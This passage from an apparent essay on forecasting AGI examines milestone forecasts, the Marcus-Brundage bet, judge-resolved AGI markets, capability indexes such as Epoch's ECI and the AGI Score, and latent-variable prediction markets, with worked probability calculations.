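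| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not met, but close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a game as good as one of two that Cotra admires | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish | Unclear |

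The Olympiad result is the clearest, because several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 in July. The Pokémon result took more interpretation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and in June the company's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Cotra thinks a ten-year-old would take about as long.

She would rather compare computing than hours because she is interested in how well an agent learns while it plays. She puts a child's brain at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a word or part of one). In 50 hours the child would use 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens, or 2,500 for every second of play. The model probably processed fewer, which would mean it learned with less computing than the child. But neither figure includes what the player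 knew at the start, and the web has guides to Pokémon, as it does to Montezuma's Revenge.

Cotra's harder game task deals with this problem. She chose Slay the Spire 2, which hadn't yet come out in January, because a model could have memorized much more about the first game. Her January rules called for a similarly complicated game released later if a model had also trained on guides to the sequel. With that rule, the task comes close to testing general learning ability, but a fixed contract could hardly include it without naming someone to pick the game.

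So far AI has done poorly at the game. Agents in one project won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with a harness highly optimized for the game. In January Cotra set the standard as a win rate like that of a top player, but in her August review she changed it to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is easier to match. AI fell short of both standards, so the change didn't affect her scoring, but in a market a change like this could affect who is paid.

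### Abilities that nobody has demonstrated

Cotra delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol. For the children's party, Fable's answer was that AI had probably organized one without anyone documenting it, while Sol's was that the task probably hadn't been met. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer but called the result unclear, because every part of the task seemed to be within AI's abilities but she couldn't find anyone using AI to do the whole job.

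She had no such doubts about the wedding. Companies would make money from an AI that could plan one alone, and she was sure she would have heard of the first. Suppose somebody starts with a 50% chance that AI can do each job, and would have a 20% chance of hearing about a success with the party and a 90% chance with the wedding. After hearing nothing, that person should lower the probability to 44% for the party (0.40/0.90) and 9% for the wedding (0.05/0.55). A rule that simply required a public demonstration would treat the two jobs alike, even though hearing nothing is weak evidence that AI can't plan the party and strong evidence that it can't plan the wedding.

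The two models' answers also show that a market using AI as its resolver would need to require evidence and specify the model's settings. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when Cotra asked the models for specific examples, the best they found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Having to name its evidence would have prevented Fable's mistake. Sol ran on its "Instant" setting for part of the conversation because of a payment problem. Traders trying to predict its ruling by asking Sol themselves might have used a different setting and got a different answer.

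It was also unclear whether the publishable paper criterion required AI to write the paper as well as do the mathematics. In the summer of 2026, AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and Cotra initially took this to mean that they had met the criterion. Readers objected that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper alone. In its August announcement of ten results, for example, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that the model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then put each proof into a form that a computer can check. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considered the forecast beaten "in spirit".

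A similar bet ended the same way. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt staked $750 against $250 from the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Litt would lose if, by 2030, AI could autonomously produce number theory papers that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt was both bettor and judge, which would normally invite suspicion, but in August 2026 he conceded more than three years early. He said that AI had not yet produced such a paper but that he expected one very soon.

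Litt's honesty is reassuring, but a market on who would win that bet could have paid YES before the event happened. He also said that he had once imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, and that this had turned out to be "definitely not true". The models did high-quality work in only a small part of mathematics, so even a correct YES would have been weaker evidence of general ability than he expected when he agreed to the terms.

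A judge's rulings on the two unclear items could change Cotra's score by 400 points. Under Metaculus' Baseline formula, each of her ten forecasts would earn 68 points or lose 132. She would gain 136 points from the pair if the judge accepted the party and rejected the paper, and lose 264 if the judge did the opposite. The most she could earn from the other eight forecasts combined is 544.

Cotra estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted, but she doesn't raise her forecasts for more extreme developments to match. She picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI, probably in part because developers can train a model on anything with a clear test of success. Her results fit this explanation, since AI is well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics. Question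 writers have the same bias because they also need tasks that are easy to specify.

### Eight tasks out of ten

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms, which Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out, require AI to be able to do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

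1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters.
2. Do much the same for new novels, reading between the lines as ordinary people do.
3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies of *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
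6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If AI can do eight of the tasks, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Someone who cared only about the money would need to put the chance of eight successes above 20/22, or 91%, to take Brundage's side. But according to a footnote, both men will donate their stakes whoever wins, and the bet decides only who chooses the charities, so Brundage could reasonably take his side at a lower probability. Forecasters were far less confident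 than Brundage. In an early copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters together gave him a 17% chance.

The judges, whom the two men choose together, have broad discretion and can take months. They decide whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has tried it. This avoids the problem that Metaculus' "weakly general" question has with Montezuma's Revenge. Ten completely separate systems don't qualify, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, and the judges also decide how general the result is.

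Requiring eight successes also makes the bet less fragile than an all-or-nothing bundle. If each of ten tasks has a 0.8 chance of success and they are independent,

P(all ten) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

P(at least eight) = 45 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2² + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 + 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.68

Suppose one task becomes impossible to judge and counts as a failure. The chance of passing all ten falls to zero, while the chance of passing at least eight of the remaining nine is still 0.44.

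In practice the tasks aren't independent. Suppose AI progress is fast or slow with equal probability, and that each task has a 0.95 chance of success if it is fast and 0.65 if it is slow. Each task still has a 0.8 chance overall. But the chance of all ten rises from 0.11 to 0.31, while the chance of at least eight falls slightly, from 0.68 to 0.63. If the tasks always succeeded or failed together, both chances would be 0.8. Correlation therefore reduces the advantage of requiring most of the list rather than all of it. It also makes Cotra's ten forecasts a weaker test of her judgment than ten unrelated ones, because one surprise about the pace of AI can affect all of them.

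A low threshold has the opposite weakness. In an earlier bet, Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett took even odds that no more than one event on a list of AI milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. A stored copy of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* shows them with an 8% chance of winning. If a list has ten independent events, each with a 20% chance of occurring, the chance of at least two is 62%. A generous ruling on a single event would also give the other side one of the two it needs.

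Marcus and Brundage's rule is harder to satisfy than it looks because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. Even if AI can do the first six and the tenth, it is one short of the eight required. As a commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out, AI must also write the Pulitzer-caliber books, write the Oscar-caliber screenplays or make the Nobel-caliber discoveries. If the seven were certain and each of the other three had an independent 10% chance, Brundage would win 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). A reader of the original post objected that few people could do any of those three. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if a system matched most professionals at intellectual work.

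### Where the ten tasks stand

Taylor wrote in *2025 in AI predictions* that, at the end of 2025, AI could perhaps do the reading task but certainly couldn't do as many as four of the ten tasks. Neither bettor appears to have published a tally since then. The evidence has changed most for task 10.

*Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how the mathematician Scott Armstrong and his collaborators translated five substantial proofs and two further papers within about three weeks. The proofs for which he reports times took one or two days each. A supervising AI agent divided the work among up to 12 others, and the key statements were "frozen" so that the agents couldn't replace them with easier ones. He used subscriptions costing $200 a month, far below the bet's suggested budget.

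The bet's test for this task is stricter, however. Under a clarification, the AI should succeed with 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, whereas all five proofs that Armstrong names concern partial differential equations. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would get all 20 only 36% of the time. The eight-out-of-ten rule therefore includes a task that itself allows no failures. The clarification does limit the test to proofs that rely on mathematics already in a computer-readable library, or within reach of one, and the judges make the final decision.

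Task 4 also looks close to being met. GPT-6 Astra has played unfamiliar games at human speed and finished Portal, though "almost any new video game" includes many that are harder to control. Whether Task 6 is met depends on what the judges count as code. One of Armstrong's projects was 414,000 lines long, and the checking software rejects any proof with a logical gap, but the judges may well expect an ordinary application written for somebody who can't program.

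For task 9, the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and whether solving famous problems shifts a paradigm. One of OpenAI's ten results answered a central question in group theory, and finding all ten took about $2,000 of computing at list prices, so cost won't be the obstacle.

Writing seems to be the weak point. In August, Cotra remarked that AI agents still wrote poorly, and thought this alone might keep her paper forecast from being met in 2026. Tasks 3, 7 and 8 all depend on excellent prose, so if AI's writing doesn't improve enough, all three fail and Brundage loses. The judges' standards matter just as much. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the author counts a task as done only if the result is good enough to use in practice. An article by Claude Opus 4.5 looked fine on the surface, and a less demanding reader might have passed it, but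 it had so many problems of style and accuracy that the author would have preferred to start again.

### One definition and one judge

In some markets, a judge applies a definition of AGI instead of checking a list of tasks. A Manifold user called dreev based one on the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to Manifold's copy of the rules, dreev wants a market that won't resolve YES on a technicality. The AI must make sense as a replacement for a human employee in ordinary cases, so a system that is both slower and more expensive than a person doesn't count. Passing a long, adversarial Turing test is necessary but not enough.

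The rules were unfinished, and dreev told people not to trade until they had asked enough questions. One person asked whether an AI would count if it could meet the criteria in principle but nobody had packaged it into a suitable worker. Dreev was inclined to say no, which is the opposite of Marcus and Brundage's rule about feasibility. Another person posted six criteria drafted by an AI model, including a 90% success rate on assigned tasks. Dreev preferred to ask whether employers hiring for remote jobs generally choose AI over people, perhaps with a college-educated worker in a rich country as the standard. He also planned to bet in the market, and promised to explain his reasoning and let someone else make the final decision if necessary.

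*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve YES only if its creator believed that AI had qualified and most industry experts agreed. The creator basically expected weak AGI to arrive but bet on NO because the experts probably wouldn't recognize it. Traders posed hypothetical cases to find out how the creator would rule. When asked what would happen if nobody had run the Turing test but experts thought an AI would pass, the creator repeated the general rule. The thread contains no answer to what would happen if the experts were satisfied but the AI clearly couldn't finish Montezuma's Revenge.

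The "AGI before 2026" market, whose creator deleted his account, is part of a series by a user called RemNi, with one market for each year. Its traders were betting on different rulings about the same AI systems. Besides disputing the Turing test, they argued over what the requirement to learn from experience meant. In the comments on Manifold, one claimed that dreev's definition was too weak because an AI could replace a programmer on a particular project without learning from experience. Another replied that an AI able to do most remote jobs would almost have to learn on the job. A third had bet NO, assuming the market would resolve YES only once AGI was obvious to the general public.

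In November 2025 the site's moderators linked RemNi's markets to *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which is probably dreev's market. According to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, RemNi's market resolves NO if the linked market resolves NO for the relevant year and all earlier ones. A YES in the linked market only leads to a closer examination. This makes YES harder to reach than under either definition alone.

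The markets for 2023, 2024 and 2025 have expired. If the definition was read consistently, none of them can have resolved YES, because AGI before 2026 would also have been AGI before 2027, and the 2027 market was still trading at 3% in May 2026.

Prices for later deadlines fell sharply while AI improved. The early-2025 figures come from Forecasting AI Futures' *Forecasting AGI*, and the others come from stored copies of the markets, including Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?*

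| AGI before | Price in 2025 | Price in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% (May) | 3% |
| 2028 | 47% (early in the year) | 15% |
| 2029 | 57% (early in the year) | 29% |

The passage of time explains only part of this. In early 2025 the chance of AGI that year stood at 14%. Traders who then learned only that 2025 had passed without it should have put AGI before 2028 at

(0.47 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.38

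but by May 2026 the price was 15%. One trader suggested that people had realized RemNi was gone and that the moderators would be "predictably more conservative". Another blamed fading enthusiasm after OpenAI's o3.

The first explanation could account for the whole fall. Suppose traders see a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most remote jobs by the deadline, and a 15% chance that it will also learn from experience as people do. A lenient judge would require only the first ability, and a strict judge would require both. If the two judges are equally likely, the price should be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15, or about 38%. If traders become sure that the judge will be strict, the price drops to 15% without any news about AI. These probabilities are invented, and other causes surely contributed to the fall, but a reader of the price chart couldn't tell whether traders had changed their minds about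 the judge or about the technology.

The comments in 2026 contain a similar disagreement. One trader linked to an article in *Nature* that said the evidence for human-level AI was clear. An account run by three copies of Claude Opus 4.6 argued that they were not AGI because they kept nothing they learned unless they wrote it down. The price was 3%, so traders evidently expected the moderators to agree with the Claude copies.

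### Judgment or fixed rules

The best argument for a judge is that fixed criteria can resolve a market in a way nobody intended, as they did in Polymarket's contract on an Olympiad gold. A judge asked whether AI could win gold would have said yes. Judges can also replace a game that a model has memorized, or accept that a task is feasible even if nobody has a reason to perform it. This discretion makes a YES more likely when the capability exists and less likely when a developer has merely prepared for the test.

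Fixed rules let traders find flaws before they bet. Anyone could read Polymarket's sources, suspect an open-source requirement and adjust the price. Traders reading RemNi's definition, however, could not have learned that its author would leave and that moderators would tie the market to somebody else's. One trader pointed out that cancelling such a market is no remedy, because people who had already sold at a profit would have to give the money back years later.

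The creator of a Manifold market on Marcus's predictions for 2029 decided to resolve it by "general consensus" and decided not to bet in it because that standard was vague. When another user offered tighter criteria from a similar market, the creator agreed that they were better defined but doubted that they would produce the correct answer more often.

A definition settled by a judge probably suits a broad question about AGI better than a list of tasks does, provided that the judge has no stake in the outcome and the rules name a successor. Traders also need to know how strict the judge is. Those in the "weak AGI" market sensibly asked its creator questions to find out. A judge could answer a dozen such questions before trading opens and treat the answers as binding. In a market on remote workers, one question might be whether an AI that does most office jobs but forgets everything overnight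 would count.

Numerical thresholds can narrow the judge's discretion further. *AI and Its Consequences* includes a forecast about a system that detects when a chess player breaks the rule that a touched piece must be moved. Evaluators have to agree that the system is about as reliable as a careful person. Under the criteria, it should also miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable grounds for its decision in more than 90% of ambiguous cases. The evaluators still have to decide which cases are ambiguous, but traders have much less to guess about than when a question depends on what somebody means by AGI.

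## Combining many measures: capability indexes and latent-variable markets

Marcus and Brundage's bet gives writing a good obituary the same weight as making a Nobel-caliber discovery. A capability index combines a model's results on many tests into a single number, using a formula that can account for differences in difficulty. A forecasting question can then resolve on that number, ideally without a judge. The research group Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis each publish an index and update it as new models appear. A third index, the AGI Score, comes from a 2025 paper that tries to give AGI a measurable definition.

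### Putting different tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs results on only a few of them, so a plain average would favor models that had taken the easy ones. Epoch AI avoids this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Its basic curve is

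P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is the slope, which determines how sharply success depends on the gap between the two. In an exam, P is the chance that a student gets one question right. Epoch AI uses the curve for the score that a model should get on a whole benchmark. (Arena's ratings use the same curve, with a rival model in place of the test.) A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

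Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ability of 150 should get

1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 0.72

on ARC-AGI, and 0.59 on WeirdML. To climb from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own difficulty, but it says little about models far above or below it, because they all score near 100% or 0%.

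The software estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone. A simplified example shows how it can compare models that took different sets of tests. Suppose every slope is 0.1, and an old model scores 73% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. Its ability must be 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 below the hard test's, so the hard test is 20 points harder. A new model takes only the hard test and scores 73%. Its ability is therefore 10 points above the hard test's difficulty and 20 above the old model's ability, and it should score about 95% on the easy test. If no model had taken both tests, and no chain of other tests and models connected them, the scores wouldn't be enough to determine how much harder one test was than the other.

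Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. It calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves, but differences between them can be compared. When the index came out, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can finish with a 50% success rate. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174, 24 points above GPT-5 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the old relationship still held, Fable 5.2 could handle tasks about 28 times as long as GPT-5 could (2^4.8).

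No point on this scale marks human ability. A question about when a model will reach 180 is precise, but someone would still have to argue that a score of 180 is relevant to AGI.

### Averages and the zeros they hide

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 15% of the weight to AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions. Accuracy accounts for 10 of those 15 points. The other five reward a low "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

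Suppose a model can reliably answer 40% of the questions and would guess correctly on a tenth of the rest. If it declines to answer the rest, it scores 0.10 × 40 + 0.05 × 100 = 9 index points. If it always guesses, its accuracy rises to 46% but its hallucination rate goes to 100%, and it scores 4.6. The model is surely more useful when it doesn't guess, but its knowledge is the same in both cases. The 4.4-point difference comes from the firm's decision to penalize guessing. That penalty is sensible for a firm that advises software developers, but it has little to do with general ability.

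The AGI Score has a more principled list of components. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow ones based on which test results tend to correlate. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, and a system that does all the tasks scores 100%, which the paper treats as AGI.

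| Ability (each out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

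GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but no higher on long-term memory storage, which covers remembering a story, a procedure or a user's corrections from earlier sessions. A later system could reach 90% by scoring full marks on everything else, but few employers would consider it 90% as useful as a human colleague if it couldn't remember the previous day's work.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, would give that system a much lower score. If any result is zero, the mean is zero. A system with 1% in memory and 100% elsewhere would score 0.01^0.1, or about 63%, compared with an ordinary average of about 90%. A question writer could also set a minimum for each ability, as Metaculus' question 5121 does for each field of an earlier benchmark by Hendrycks. A high threshold for the total also helps somewhat, because a system with 95% overall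 can't have lost more than five points of that total in any one ability.

Of the abilities in the AGI Score, long-term storage and on-the-spot reasoning also come closest to general learning ability in Chollet's sense. Reasoning includes working out an unstated rule from feedback, much as players do in ARC's games. The two abilities make up a fifth of the score, so most of a rise in it could reflect knowledge and skills a system already has. Counting these is reasonable, since well-educated adults know a lot, but two systems with the same score may learn at very different speeds.

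Epoch AI's index hides differences between abilities too. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it led the index with 166, to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee finds that Astra performed like a model with a general score of 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 got 167. A buyer choosing a programming assistant by the general index would have picked the weaker model for that work. If none of the benchmarks covers an ability, failing at it doesn't lower the index at all.

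### Questions that resolve on an index

Combining tests gives some protection against a developer who prepares for one of them. In an equally weighted average of ten tests, raising one result from 50% to 90% adds only four percentage points. But Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate models whose developers train for the benchmarks in it, and sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index also includes scores that developers report themselves and may have cherry-picked. Epoch AI relies on its own tests and independent leaderboards to limit the effect of cherry-picking.

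Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* splits possible scores into five-point ranges. In March 2026, after about two dozen people had traded, traders thought 170 to 175 was the most likely range, at 29%, and gave a 62% chance to a score of at least 170. By April, that chance had risen to 73%. These forecasts look good so far, since Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, within the range traders had favored. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models in September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen from GPT-5.2 Pro's 155 in December 2025 to only 169 a year later.

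It is also only a point below the next range, and a score can change after a model's release. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others even if their own results haven't changed. By November, Astra's score had gone from 166 to 169. That month Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Suppose the record stands at exactly 174 and revisions before the end of the year shift it by an amount with a standard deviation of one point. The record then has a 16% chance of reaching 175, which would change the winning range without anybody releasing a better model.

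Small technical choices can also matter. The new method can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI counts it as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken at face value would put a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 46 points above. The full calculation allows for noise and for the model's other results, so the real effect is much smaller. But Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still affects the results. It will matter more as models score 100% more often.

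Another rule could exclude the system forecasters most want to know about. Epoch AI lists a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored over 90% on nearly every benchmark would not be listed until Epoch AI added harder ones.

Under the Manifold market's rules, if Epoch AI changes its method, scale or set of benchmarks, the question resolves using the latest official scores at the end of the year. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, has the final say, so resolution still depends on a person's judgment. If the scores "change their meaning", he may convert them or declare the question ambiguous. He may also adjust or disqualify scores that were substantially raised by contamination, or where running the AI cost more than paying a person to do the same work. The rules mention 37 benchmarks, and checking those conditions for each would be a huge job.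 Since Epoch AI publishes its code, he could at least remove a disputed result and recalculate the index.

A question writer can avoid part of the problem by wording the threshold as a comparison, such as "at least as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet." That threshold is 170 today. If Epoch AI renumbered the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood at 100 and GPT-5 at 200, the threshold would become 300, and the same models would qualify. Revised estimates could still change which models qualify.

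New versions are a bigger problem for a weighted average. Version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' index averaged ten benchmarks, three of them new, and GPT-5.2 led it with 51, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. If the best model averages 90% on three old tests and 30% on their replacements, and all ten benchmarks count equally, its index falls by 18 points. Epoch AI's method would estimate that the new tests were harder and leave the model's score roughly unchanged. Version 4.1 was out by mid-June 2026, when Zvi's *AI #173* covered it. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, with improved AI graders that raised scores slightly. Claude Opus 5 led that version with 63, 12 points above GPT-5.2's score on version 4.0, but nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to better models.

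Metaculus had a question on the highest score in this index on 31 August 2026, less than four weeks after that update. Forecasters on such a question need to know which version of the index counts. If the latest version counts, they are partly predicting what the publisher will change. If the question uses the version from when it opened, the publisher may stop running that version. A fairer rule would adjust for the change by using models with scores under both versions. If their scores fell by seven points on average, the resolver could add seven points to any new model's score before comparing it with the old threshold.

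A question also has to name its index, because indexes can disagree about the same models. Epoch AI initially scored GPT-6 Astra four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis' index scored Astra no higher than its predecessor. The name "ECI" may not identify a single index either. According to *Epoch AI*, an online note about the organization, Anthropic has its own version, which uses mostly internal benchmarks and gives scores that aren't comparable with the public ones.

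The AGI Score has the opposite difficulty from Epoch AI's index. Its 100% mark has an obvious meaning, but no organization has to publish a score for each new model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their definition as a collection of tasks, not a dataset or an automatic test. Anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Without a fixed set of questions, developers would find it hard to train for the test, but two assessors may reach different totals. A contract would have to name the assessor and settle questions such as whether a model that keeps notes in a file has long-term memory. That decision could change the score by as much as ten percentage points.

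### Betting on an ability nobody can observe

An index estimates an ability after the tests have been run. The forecaster tailcalled, who opened the Manifold market on whether question 5121 is too weak, proposed using a latent variable to forecast such an ability directly. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody can observe but that affects several things people can observe.

tailcalled's *Latent variables for prediction markets* (2023) gives the example of whether AI will soon code better than people. Four markets might each use a different proxy: a programming benchmark, a programming competition, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson declaring that AI codes better than humans, and a halving of the number of human software engineers. Suppose each market spreads its forecast over decades, and their average dates are five years apart. The four events might happen in that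 order with five years between them. Or they might happen in almost any order, with the averages telling the reader very little. Separate markets can't distinguish these cases, because neither the prices nor the dates show how closely the four events are connected. If the connection is strong, a benchmark result is an early warning that jobs will change. If it is weak, the benchmark may be a poor proxy.

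In a latent-variable market, traders bet on the ability itself and on how strongly each indicator depends on it. Let y stand for the level of ability and x₁ to xₙ for the indicators' outcomes. The market assumes that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y)

where the sum runs over the possible levels of y. (If ability varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.) In other words, once the level of ability is known, the indicators are independent of each other. This makes the market far simpler to run. Ten yes/no indicators have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, so a complete forecast needs 1,023 separate probabilities. With two levels of ability, the market needs only 21: one for the chance that ability is high, and two for each indicator.

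Traders can bet in two ways. A trader with news about AI in general, such as a researcher who has found a better training method, changes P(y), the forecast of ability. If ability is continuous, the trader can move this forecast up or down, or narrow it. A trader who knows something about one indicator, such as a shortcut that makes a benchmark easy, changes P(xᵢ | y) for that indicator alone. In tailcalled's demonstration, this trader enters the indicator's chance of success when ability is high and when it is low, and an S-shaped curve connects the two probabilities, as in item response theory.

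In a simple example, ability is either "high" or "low", and traders put the chance of "high" at 0.4. The three indicators could be a strong result on newly written games, a pass in a long Turing test, and employers preferring AI for most remote jobs.

| Indicator | Chance of YES if high | Chance of YES if low |
|---|---|---|
| New games | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Turing test | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Remote jobs | 0.6 | 0.1 |

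Suppose the results are YES, NO and YES. The two explanations have these probabilities:

high: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0648

low: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0084

The chance of "high" is now 0.0648 / (0.0648 + 0.0084), or about 0.89. If the results arrive one at a time, the probability goes from 0.40 to 0.75, down to 0.56 after the failed Turing test, and then up to 0.89. The failed test only lowers the probability, whereas in a bundle like Metaculus' "weakly general" question, one failure means the question resolves NO.

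### What the market pays for

Nobody ever rules on whether ability was "high". The market pays traders only for making the actual outcomes of the indicators more likely. Each trader's score is

log₂ [P(outcomes) after the trade / P(outcomes) before the trade]

where the formula above gives both probabilities. Before any trade, the market in the example gave YES, NO, YES a probability of 0.0648 + 0.0084 = 0.0732. A trader who raised the chance of "high" from 0.4 to 0.6 would have increased this to 0.1028, and would earn log₂(0.1028/0.0732), or 0.49. The table compares her bet with one by somebody who thinks that even a highly able system often fails Turing tests, perhaps because it refuses to lie.

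| Bet | YES, NO, YES | All three YES | All three NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance of "high" from 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.49 | +0.57 | −0.56 |
| Lower the Turing test's chance if high from 0.7 to 0.5 | +0.67 | −0.47 | +0.01 |

The first trader's bet raises the forecasts for all three indicators at once, from 48% to 62% for new games, from 46% to 54% for the Turing test, and from 30% to 40% for remote jobs. tailcalled compares this to buying an index fund. The second trader's payoff depends almost entirely on the Turing test. His bet pays very little if all three indicators fail, because the market's estimate of ability would then be low, and he made no claim about low-ability systems.

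A trader's score depends only on the forecasts just before and just after the trade, so later trades can't affect it. To keep payouts from being negative, tailcalled's version charges each trader up front and pays out once the indicators resolve.

Someone still has to choose the indicators, and tailcalled recommends at least three. With two that are imperfectly related, the ability might match the first closely and the second loosely, or the reverse, and the outcomes can't show which. More indicators also reduce the noise. If n indicators each have a 50% chance of success and the same slope a, the ratio of signal to noise is a√n / 2. With a slope of 1, four indicators give a ratio of 1, which tailcalled suggests as a rough minimum, and 16 give a ratio of 2.

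A varied set of indicators also protects against questions that nobody can resolve. Metaculus had to resolve a question about the Loebner medal as Ambiguous. A latent-variable market could still have paid traders on the remaining indicators, and its estimate of general ability would have become less certain but not useless.

### Objections, and why nobody trades these markets yet

The proposal is hard to explain, which may be its biggest problem. One reader who praised it as real progress said they didn't fully understand it, and warned that extra effort puts people off when many ordinary Metaculus questions already attract only a few dozen forecasters. Thin trading would do more harm here than in an ordinary market, because traders have to supply two numbers for each indicator as well as a forecast of the ability. tailcalled agreed that the demonstration had confused people, asked for a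 designer's help, and later preferred a version where traders choose between named scenarios, because it would be easier to understand.

A Manifold developer doubted that such a simple model could handle something as complicated as a war, and expected most of the predictive value to come from people betting directly on the latent variable. tailcalled largely agreed, replying that the indicators are mainly there to make it possible to score people's predictions about something with no objective definition, not to calculate the answer automatically. This reply suits AGI well, because nearly all the trouble with AGI contracts comes from the definition.

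The developer also worried that prices would be less accurate if traders couldn't sell before the indicators resolved, and the original proposal had no neat way to let them. In the comments, tailcalled suggested having software search for the trade that would guarantee the largest profit, which would act much like a sale, but didn't know how well this would work. Adding or dropping indicators midway is easier, because the change can count as a trade by the market's owner and leave everyone else's score unchanged.

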